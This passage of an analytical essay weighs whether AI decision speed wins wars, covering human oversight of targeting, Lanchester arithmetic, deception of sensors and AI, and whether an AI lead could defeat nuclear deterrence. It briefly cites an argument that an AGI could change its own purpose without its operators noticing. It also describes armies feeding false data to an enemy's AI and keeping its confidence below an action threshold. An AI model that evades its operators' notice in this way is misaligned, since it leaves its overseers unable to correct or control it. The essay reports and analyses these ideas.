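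Sometimes the situation itself leaves little time to decide, as when a government has less than 30 minutes between a nuclear launch and impact. Some officials hope that AI will detect launches sooner, giving leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system might be wrong on the one occasion that matters, so leaders must spend time verifying its warning. If the software saves three minutes and checking it takes five, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

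In other cases, commanders create the shortage by expecting people to keep pace with the software, as the sources in Gaza described. Staff then have personal reasons to agree with the machine. Officers can blame the AI if they accept a bad recommendation, but will take the blame themselves if they override one and that goes wrong. Accepting a listed target is also easier, since finding reasons to reject it may take hours.

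They argue that human control is meaningful only if people can judge whether the software's picture of the situation is correct, weigh and filter its recommendations, and foresee the likely effects of an attack. They want designers to deliberately slow the process at high-stakes decisions, commanders to make clear who is responsible for what, and training to teach operators to doubt the system as well as use it. They also want these duties written into a treaty or, failing that, military manuals, although the debate about legal limits has concentrated on autonomous weapons.

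Their argument about what can happen is hard to dispute, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does, because the main case is Gaza, where the sources are anonymous and disputed. It also needs a comparison with what people did before the software arrived. For example, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 after a misidentification, and the Pentagon built up its civilian protection teams in response.

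### When people overrule the machine

The best-known refusal took place in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. As Rodriguez recounts, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov did not report an attack, because he reasoned that a real one would involve far more than five. He had very little time and no proof, but he could check the warning against his general idea of how a nuclear war would begin. No comparable account of a commander rejecting Maven's advice seems to have become public. Any refusals would probably be secret, and analysts who discard a false label in a yellow box are unlikely to make the news.

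Judging by published test results, such corrections were probably once routine. According to Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time in US military testing as of 2024. At that rate, a staff that accepted every identification would have attacked many wrong targets. Maven has improved since, but people find it harder to stay alert for errors they rarely see.

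Software can also quickly check people's work and give them a reason to stop. After Minab, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some.

The military adopted Maven because it had more information than its people could read. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, who directed the original Maven project, said that before such tools analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

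An army that saves that much labor can use some of it to check targets. It could add 180 people to the 20 soldiers just to look for schools among the targets, and still need only a tenth of the old staff. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon instead cut Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one.

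## Does the faster side win?

For most of the Iran campaign, American officers had time to examine their targets, so keeping people in command put the United States at little disadvantage. Lacey, however, has in mind a war in which the enemy's machines decide faster. Nobody has fought such a war, but in January 2026 seven researchers at RAND, an American research organization, examined what would hold back an army even if its AI were as capable as anyone could want.

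Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, examined four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, they assumed that AI had removed human brainpower as a bottleneck. They concluded that the US military should use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience," a list that does not include quick decisions. They still expect AI to matter greatly, and think armies that only add it to their current methods will lose to armies that rethink those methods.

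### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 simple ones

In the RAND report's best-known example, 950 simple aircraft defeat 300 excellent ones, each nine times as effective as a simple one. The calculation uses the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out around the time of the First World War.

Lanchester supposed that each side loses aircraft in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. A larger force therefore has two advantages: it fires more shots, and the enemy's shots destroy a smaller share of it. Suppose a simple aircraft shoots down an average of one enemy every 100 minutes, and a good one shoots down nine in the same time. In the first minute, the 300 good aircraft destroy 27 of the 950 simple ones, or 2.8 percent. The 950 destroy between nine and ten of the 300, or 3.2 percent. The better force shoots down almost three times as many aircraft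 as it loses, but it loses a larger share of its own aircraft, and its disadvantage grows as the battle goes on.

If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the one with the higher product of effectiveness and numbers squared:

- 300 good aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- 950 simple aircraft: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The difference is 92,500. Its square root, about 304, is the number of simple aircraft still flying when the last good one falls.

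The ninefold advantage comes from a comparison of aircraft from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, a propeller plane, and the law implies that the Americans needed only slightly more than three times as many aircraft to beat it. Burdette and colleagues suggest that no side is likely to do much better than nine to one against a sophisticated enemy. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for that limit, and a stealth fighter that can shoot before the enemy sees it might exceed it. The swarm's margin in the example is also narrow, since the 300 would win if they were 10.1 times as effective instead of nine. ScienceBlog therefore overstates the result when it writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time."

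Cost is a stronger argument for having more aircraft. RAND estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. The price of 300 J-20s would buy 1,410 of the robots, and each J-20 would then have to be more than 22 times as effective as a robot for the J-20s to win. Robots also need no pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

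The law assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy, that nobody runs out of ammunition, that no reinforcements arrive and that neither side retreats. Changing these assumptions can reverse the result.

| How the battle goes | Who is left |
|---|---|
| All aircraft fight at once | About 304 simple aircraft |
| The simple aircraft arrive in two equal waves | About 200 good aircraft |
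| Aircraft fight only in one-on-one duels | About 194 good aircraft |
| All fight at once, but each good aircraft has four missiles and half of them hit | At least 350 simple aircraft |

In this calculation, faster decisions raise effectiveness, which the law does not square. If a drone needs ten minutes to reach its target, a 90-second review before launch lengthens each attack by 15 percent. An army that reviews every launch can make up for that with 7 percent more drones, or 322 against 300. But no number of extra missile-defense batteries helps if the incoming missile arrives before the review ends.

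Speed could matter much more if it let one side choose where to fight. The good aircraft lose to 950 enemies at once but beat the same 950 in two waves, so a force fast enough to catch half of the enemy at a time can defeat an enemy it couldn't beat in a single battle. Husain's claim that a small force under AI control could always gather superior strength depends on this effect, which requires the fast side to know where each half of the enemy is.

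### Finding what the enemy hides

Burdette and colleagues expect AI to make armies better at both finding enemy forces and hiding their own. It can help find forces by quickly combining reports from large numbers of sensors. To hide them, a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception, would direct swarms of decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Edward Geist, one of the seven researchers, proposed the idea with Marjory Blumenthal in War on the Rocks in 2019. Geist and Blumenthal doubted that software for detecting fakes would help much, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, and an enemy can plant signs of forgery in its genuine signals.

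More intelligence cannot supply missing information. Suppose an army hides ten missile launchers among 990 decoys. The enemy's sensors identify 90 percent of the launchers but also mistake 10 percent of the decoys for launchers. The target list then contains nine launchers and 99 decoys, so a commander who fires one missile at each target wastes 11 of every 12 missiles and leaves one launcher untouched. A faster computer would produce the same list sooner. A more capable one might identify decoys by the absence of fuel trucks, but the army could send a few trucks to the decoys too.

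Combining sensor reports is also mathematically hard. If three sensors each detect the same ten vehicles, software has to work out which detections belong together, and there are about 13 trillion ways to match them. With 20 vehicles, the number of ways has 37 digits. Computer scientists call the general problem NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. In practice, software can discard most of the possible matches because they are absurd, and air traffic systems track thousands of aircraft with approximate methods. But a deceiver can make the problem harder by creating many plausible matches, for instance by moving identical decoys close together.

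An army can also see everything and misunderstand it. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* recounts that the Romans could see virtually all of Hannibal's forces at Cannae in 216 BC. They attacked his center, as he expected, and his stronger troops on the wings surrounded them and destroyed nearly the whole army. If the Romans had reached the same conclusion faster, they would only have entered the trap earlier. A modern AI has presumably been trained on accounts of Cannae, so its opponent would need a trick that its training didn't cover.

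The danger grows when software acts on its own reading of a situation. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, describes a shift from Boyd's cycle to "Predict-Act," in which a system forecasts an event and responds as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. White thinks this works against rapid threats but leaves the system vulnerable to deception and likely to miss rare, unexpected events. An enemy that worked out the threshold could disguise a real attack to keep the system's confidence just below it, or use decoys to trigger the response until the defender ran out of missiles.

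Armies are already preparing for this kind of contest. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the People's Liberation Army teaches troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's AI and to flood its computers with noise. It also trains them to notice when their own machines are wrong.

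Errors of this kind can happen without an enemy. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. A navy that acts faster on such a conclusion has less time to discover the mistake.

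### Friction, ammunition and distance

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, fatigue and misunderstandings that make even simple things difficult in war. Roger McDermott finds the same problem in Ukraine, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti's summary of his article for the Modern War Institute. Drones have changed what commanders can see, and networks have changed how fast they can communicate, but frightened and exhausted soldiers with broken communications still have to carry out the orders. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the fear and exhaustion, but the machines would still break down, lose their radio links and run out of power.

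Friction is one reason armies use mission command, and Burdette and colleagues expect them to keep it. They don't expect AI to push armies toward either a single machine that directs everything or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other does not. That would still be true with smarter software at both levels.

This argument is about where an army should make decisions, not whether people should make them. The RAND finding is as consistent with Lacey's command agents as with a human captain.

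Ammunition limits a fast army more directly. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre estimates that in the war with Iran, the United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors and 50 to 80 percent of its interceptors for THAAD, another missile defense system. Replacing them will take years. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million, while the Shahed drones Iran launched cost $35,000 each, or perhaps only $7,000.

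These prices make the problem look a little worse than it is, since a $4 million missile that saves a $300 million radar plane is worth buying. Cheaper interceptors also exist, including the American Merops at about $15,000. Still, an army that has fired its last interceptor cannot shoot down the next drone, however quickly its software identifies it. Better software can make the stock last longer by choosing which drones to ignore, whether or not people are in command.

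Distance has the same effect on larger movements. A ship traveling at 20 knots takes about 12 days to get from San Diego to Taiwan. If a cabinet spends a day debating whether to send it, that adds about 8 percent to the time it takes to arrive. A machine that decided in a second would save that day but wouldn't shorten the voyage. Governments usually deal with distance by placing forces near a likely battlefield in advance, a decision they have months or years to make.

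### A war ends when somebody gives up

Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to make the enemy do one's will. Destroying the enemy's weapons is a means to that end, and whether it works depends partly on the enemy. Even keen supporters of military AI accept this. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024), Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, urge the United States to lead the world in robotic warfare. They also call the nature of war "arguably, immutable," with each side trying to impose its political will on the other and fighting with imperfect information.

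The campaign against Iran shows how much military and political success can differ. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets with the fastest targeting system any army has used. Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. When Scharre wrote in June, two months after the fighting stopped, the Iranian government remained in power and kept its stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. He concluded that the United States had not achieved its objectives.

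The campaign counts against the belief that whoever finds and destroys targets fastest can dictate the peace. Lacey doesn't quite go that far. He accepts in Small Wars Journal that soldiers may have to finish the war on the ground. The campaign didn't test his own claim, because both sides kept people in command and the faster side won nearly every engagement.

Taking ground quickly can end a war, but it doesn't always. American forces seized Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, and Germany defeated France in about six in 1940. Both campaigns are good evidence that speed matters, since the slower army fell apart before it could adjust. Yet American troops then spent years fighting insurgents in Iraq, and Britain refused to make peace with Germany. Scharre recalls that the English navy beat the Spanish Armada in 1588 largely because it had made better use of cannons. The war between England and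 Spain went on for 16 more years.

### Two fast armies on a slow front

In Ukraine both sides have become much faster at finding and hitting targets, and the front has hardly moved. Small drones can attack immediately after a brief sighting. According to Scharre, they now cause most Russian casualties, and because they are always overhead, neither side can easily gather a large force.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, published by the US Army War College, traces the problem to the earlier fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. It quotes the researcher Jack Watling, who asked, in discussing that war, how an army can get a force to the enemy while it is still strong enough to fight. If both armies can hit whatever moves, the one that stays put has an advantage, and armies move more slowly even as they kill more quickly.

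Drones are not the only reason for the stalemate. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist, wrote in Foreign Affairs that neither side had won control of the air. He said both had also lost so many armored vehicles and elite troops early in the war that neither had managed a large offensive combining tanks, infantry and artillery since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry had to probe through minefields against fixed defenses. He thought these conditions partly explained why cheap drones had been so effective.

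The war in Ukraine shows what can happen when two armies speed up together, but it is weaker evidence about the war Lacey expects, in which one side is far ahead. Scharre's essay gives reasons to doubt that any army will get far ahead. Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months, in part because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones (adversarial distillation). Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best models overall. Armies take longer than that to adopt a model, so both sides may have equally good software by the time either has learned to use it.

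Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars between 1956 and 1992 and found that the two sides' military technology was, on average, less than three years apart. Winners usually differed from losers in how they used their weapons. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. On this account, the speed that matters most is how quickly an army learns, which depends on experiments, training and a willingness to give up old jobs.

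Biddle's average comes from a period of fairly steady progress. In the favorable case for self-improving AI, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and the fourth takes about two, so a three-month lead grows from half a doubling of efficiency to nearly one and a half. A company could also keep its best models secret, which would make them harder to copy. But faster progress would leave armies less time to learn each model before the next one arrived. A government that turned such a lead into better forces might still face nuclear retaliation.

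### What speed's advocates can point to

People who plan military headquarters often treat speed as decisive. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, predicts that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making will be decisive. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American staff system as a design from Napoleon's time and proposes smaller staffs with AI agents, which could cut decision time from days to minutes. When the researchers compared several designs, small staffs consistently produced more viable options than large traditional ones, and produced them faster. The summary, in the copy on The Republic of Agora (2025), concludes that "Tempo beats mass." But the comparison measured how well staffs produced options, not whether their forces won, and a force with excellent options can still run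 out of missiles.

In a trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system wrote plans in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. The company that supplied the winning software had cleaned and organized the data beforehand, which real headquarters cannot count on. One operator called the result an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

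Even so, the trial is good evidence for using AI. The gain in quality matters more than the gain in speed, since few plans for an air operation become useless in 18 minutes. An officer could spend 15 minutes checking the AI's plan and still finish before the human team, having started from a better plan than that team would have produced.

A few minutes of calculation can decide some engagements. During the Second World War, British controllers used a quick rule called the Tizzy angle to direct fighters toward German bombers. NDU Press (2026) reports that it saved several minutes per interception and raised the success rate to about 90 percent. That rate applied when the controllers knew the bombers' altitude, so the faster calculation helped because they already had good information.

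Lacey's case is also strongest in the opening exchange. Suppose two forces of 300 aircraft meet, and one fires a single volley a few seconds before the other can respond. If each aircraft fires at a different target and has a 30 percent chance of destroying it, the slower side has about 210 aircraft left when it starts shooting. Under the square law, the faster side then destroys the rest and has about 214 aircraft left. This requires the faster side to see the enemy first, and the enemy to have put most of its force within reach of the first volley.

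Cyberspace has the least friction of all. An attack program needs no factory, crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing to copy. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of experts, which AI would relieve. If so, past cyberattacks are a poor guide to how well future ones will work.

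Scholars have debated for decades whether cyberspace favors attackers or defenders. They seem to lean toward attackers but have reached no consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help defenders in the long term, because it could remove flaws from software before anyone installs it. Attackers would always have some way in, though, and one who took over the AI guarding a network would control the network. AI's help may also come too late for an army that goes to war next year with old software, because the discovery of flaws has far outpaced their repair. In the worst case, a cyberattack would disable a slower army's communications, and drones and missiles would then strike units that could no longer coordinate.

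A far more capable AI might also be better than its enemy at deception and at seeing through it. The RAND recommendations assume a sophisticated opponent that adapts, according to the key findings reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire. Against a much weaker opponent, limited information would hinder the more capable side less, because a better reasoner needs less evidence to reach the right answer. But this advantage comes from the AI's judgment, not its speed, so an army could use it with a person reading the recommendations, except where there was no time to read them.

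### Where speed matters most and least

Speed matters most when an attack is over before anyone could review the response, as in missile defense, jamming, using drones to hunt other drones and, increasingly, defending computer networks. Lacey is right that waiting for a person in these tasks can mean losing.

In an air battle or an exchange of long-range missiles, speed matters most at the start, because the first volley can give a large advantage. After that, the result depends more on numbers, ammunition and how well each side has hidden its forces. Both armies would benefit from machines that quickly move aircraft and assign weapons. An army that had a person approve each group of targets before launch would lose some of that benefit, but a somewhat larger force could make up the loss if the two sides were otherwise similar.

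Speed matters least in deciding what to fight for, whether to widen a war and when to accept terms. Leaders usually have hours or days to make these decisions, and a mistake in one can outweigh thousands of well-aimed shots. The exception would be an opening attack that destroyed so much in an hour that no decision made the next day could matter. A government that fears such an attack can automate its defenses, but it can also scatter its forces, build decoys and keep weapons in reserve, so that enough might survive the first hour to give its leaders time to think.

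## Could a sudden AI lead defeat a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons are the most important reserve for a nuclear power that has lost the first hour of a war. An AI lead would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage over that country only if it removed the country's second strike, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Several writers argue that a large enough lead would do this.

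### From months of lead to decades of weapons

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a sudden AI lead could defeat a nuclear power. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared positions, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

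Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, and that after a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough. His figures support the longer lead better. If a century of progress takes ten years, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technological gap in that war. A three-month lead equals two and a half years, which is within the range of gaps Biddle found between typical opponents in land wars. For three months to equal 25 years, research would have to run 100 times faster than normal instead of ten. Aschenbrenner's case for a lead of months therefore rests mainly on abilities that need little new hardware, above all hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces.

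The coalition also had its stealth aircraft and guided bombs in service before the war began, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Superintelligence would give a country designs for new weapons, but its factories would still have to build them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner argues that a sudden AI lead would defeat nuclear forces too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As evidence for missile defense, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. At that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through.

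In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals' conventional forces, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile.

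Jim Mitre of RAND raised a similar possibility with a US Senate subcommittee. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists first the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever gets it first a large advantage. His example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike." The phrase adapts the Cold War term "splendid first strike," which means an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Because this weapon would be software, it would avoid the manufacturing delays that Aschenbrenner's drones and interceptors face.

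Ben Zweibelson goes further and argues that AGI would be a bigger break with the past than nuclear weapons were. In his Marine Corps University article, he writes that a nuclear bomb does only what its designers built it to do, while an AGI could change its own purpose without its operators noticing. He also thinks a state that lost the race to AGI could never catch up, so its last chance to act would come just before the winner could use its AGI. He writes that for some governments, this may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike.

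Zweibelson also imagines a "phantasmal war," in which AGI floods a society with fabrications and attacks its markets and networks until people cannot tell what is real. Soldiers would not leave their barracks, and the losing side might not know it had lost. That would be one way to prevent a second strike, since people have to decide to launch one. But retaliation needs far fewer people than an ordinary war does. A submarine crew on patrol doesn't read social media and needs only an order it trusts, and Zweibelson doesn't explain how the AGI would reach the crew.

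### Six hundred warheads

Suppose a country has 600 warheads, about China's total in 2025 by outside estimates, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcome for each warhead is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 600 is 0.99 to the 600th power, or about 0.2 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
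|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | less than one in a trillion |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

An attacker that destroyed 95 percent of the warheads would still face retaliation with the remaining 30. Even with a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each warhead, it would have an almost even chance of losing at least one city. Firing several missiles at each silo makes up for missiles that fail, but extra missiles don't help against a launcher the attacker cannot find.

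These odds look hopeless because the attacker has to disable 600 warheads separately. If every launch order passed through one network, and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling it with a single piece of malicious code, the defender could still launch six warheads on average, as before, because there would be a 1 percent chance that all 600 remained usable. But the chance of no retaliation would rise from 0.2 percent to 99 percent. A wonder weapon would threaten a second strike by making the warheads fail together.

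Tracking submarines would have a similar effect, because one submarine carries many warheads. If the defender has five at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of tracking each, the chance of tracking all five is 59 percent. With ten at sea, it is 35 percent. Missing even one would be very dangerous for the attacker. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

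With missile defense, an attacker's first strike would not have to destroy every enemy warhead. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If 30 warheads survived the strike and were launched, about ten would get through. With ten interceptors for each warhead, or 300 in all, the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 99 percent.

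That last figure assumes that the interceptors' misses are independent. A shared weakness here would hurt the attacker, because a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next nine.

### Could AI make the odds work?

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, believes that a large lead in AI could let a country defeat a nuclear power. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker must do at the same time. It has to stop the enemy from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines, find and destroy its mobile launchers, hit all its silos, shoot down whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that expense, rather than any physical limit, has kept anyone from doing all six.

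His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense.

But that comparison allows one interceptor for each missile. At today's 55 percent accuracy, an attacker that wanted to stop 30 warheads with 99 percent confidence would need ten interceptors for each, or $1 million per warhead. That is no cheaper than the missile, so interceptors would have to become more accurate as well as cheaper.

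Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because aerospace companies spend so much on intellectual work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold cut would also require the remaining costs of building and launching rockets to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale argues that much of that remainder also pays for engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

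The savings would pay for very large projects. One is a constellation of radar satellites that could detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions. Other satellites would carry lasers that can detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Pimpale also envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He thinks warheads could become so accurate and so small that a disarming attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

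He considers an attack most feasible in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison, most submarines are in port, and only a handful of vessels are at unknown locations. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official now also at Carnegie, gave Rodriguez the opposite judgment seven months before Pimpale's article appeared. Neither side names the other, but they address the same points. Winter-Levy notes that a search for submarines would have to cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so navies depend on sound, but the oceans are getting noisier and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.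 Pimpale's lasers would help somewhat, because some frequencies of light do penetrate water, but clouds would interrupt the search and a submarine could dive deeper.

A state whose nuclear forces are being hunted can also use cheap countermeasures. Lalwani and Winter-Levy suggest playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, hanging nets over roads, building decoy trucks and driving the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale grants that keeping a second-strike capability is usually easier than destroying one, but he argues that the side with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. Faster design may not be enough, however, if a country can hang nets in a week and the attacker has to design and launch a satellite to see under them.

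Lalwani points out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target, a problem that better technology does not remove. She asks how a president would react if an AI system produced a supposedly complete list of where China's nuclear weapons were. Engineers could test Pimpale's interceptors one at a time, which would give a president more confidence in a shield than in such a list. They still could not test the shield against a real attack with an enemy's actual decoys. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did and did not use that advantage to attack it.

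A government could try to exploit its lead without attacking, by convincing its rival that resistance was pointless. But it would have to reveal enough to be believed, and the rival would then start work on countermeasures, a dilemma Pimpale acknowledges. A secret lead is safer from countermeasures, but the government could win with it only by starting a nuclear war. It would also have to consider other nuclear powers. A Chinese attack that disarmed the United States would leave Britain and France, both US treaty allies, with their nuclear weapons.

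Large projects are hard to hide. Winter-Levy expects other states to see sensors spreading through the oceans or interceptors filling the sky, and to have time to respond. They could keep more submarines at sea and move their launchers out of garrison, which would remove the chance of an easy peacetime attack. He is more worried about software that finds new patterns in intelligence a state already collects, because nobody outside would notice the breakthrough. That could open what he calls a window of vulnerability, especially if AI improved faster than governments could adapt.

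Cyberattack combines most of the attacker's advantages because it is cheap, hard to see coming and able to disable many weapons at once. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, but the networks that connect them to the missiles are exposed. Pimpale thinks an outright hack of the warning systems is unlikely, though AI might find flaws that would delay or confuse them. Defenders have long prepared for lost communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack destroys the government. This makes cutting communications less useful to an attacker, but a crew that loses contact has to judge for itself whether Britain has been destroyed.

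The weakest part of Pimpale's case is the time an attacker would need, which he puts at two to five years once it has a sufficient lead. He estimates the current American lead over China at seven months. That lead would have to grow while factories built the hardware, which could happen if AI research keeps accelerating, and the rival would have to fail to copy the better models in the meantime. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore have the better argument about satellites and interceptors. Their argument is weaker for a weapon made only of software, where their main objection is that its owner could not be sure it would work.

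Specialists have not settled this question. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, from a joint project of RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contributors including Kreps and Brundage differed over whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available.

### How long would a secret last?

The best available evidence on how long one side can keep an AI discovery to itself comes from cryptography in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for keeping data secret. Neither attack affected any system in use.

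Over four months later, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the government's new standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

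Two rival companies had the same kind of secret at about the same time, which suggests that discovering something first may not give a lasting lead. But both companies are American and hire from the same small group of researchers, and Pimpale thinks AI laboratories have similar abilities largely because people carry secrets from one to another. A Chinese laboratory might therefore take longer to learn the same secret. The companies are also withholding their discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot tell whether one was a week or several months ahead.

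A discovery can give an advantage long after it stops being secret, because the victim still has to repair its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new post-quantum cryptography standards by mid-2027. An executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants large organizations to finish by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports.

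Military equipment is among the hardest to change. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive American systems, including military command and control, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It warned that some code built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

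A government that found such a weakness a few weeks before anyone else and kept it secret might therefore read its rival's messages for years. It could also read messages it had intercepted and stored earlier. This is the most realistic way for a lead of weeks to become a lead of years, but it works only as long as the rival's researchers do not find the same weakness.

The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, The New York Times reported, but the companies appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argue that a pause would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, a country protects itself better by looking for flaws in its own systems than by hoping nobody else will look.

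Reading a nuclear power's messages would also not by itself disarm it. Intercepted orders could reveal where mobile launchers were going, and forged ones might cause confusion. But the companies have not named the algorithms, and nobody has said publicly that the weaknesses affect nuclear command systems.

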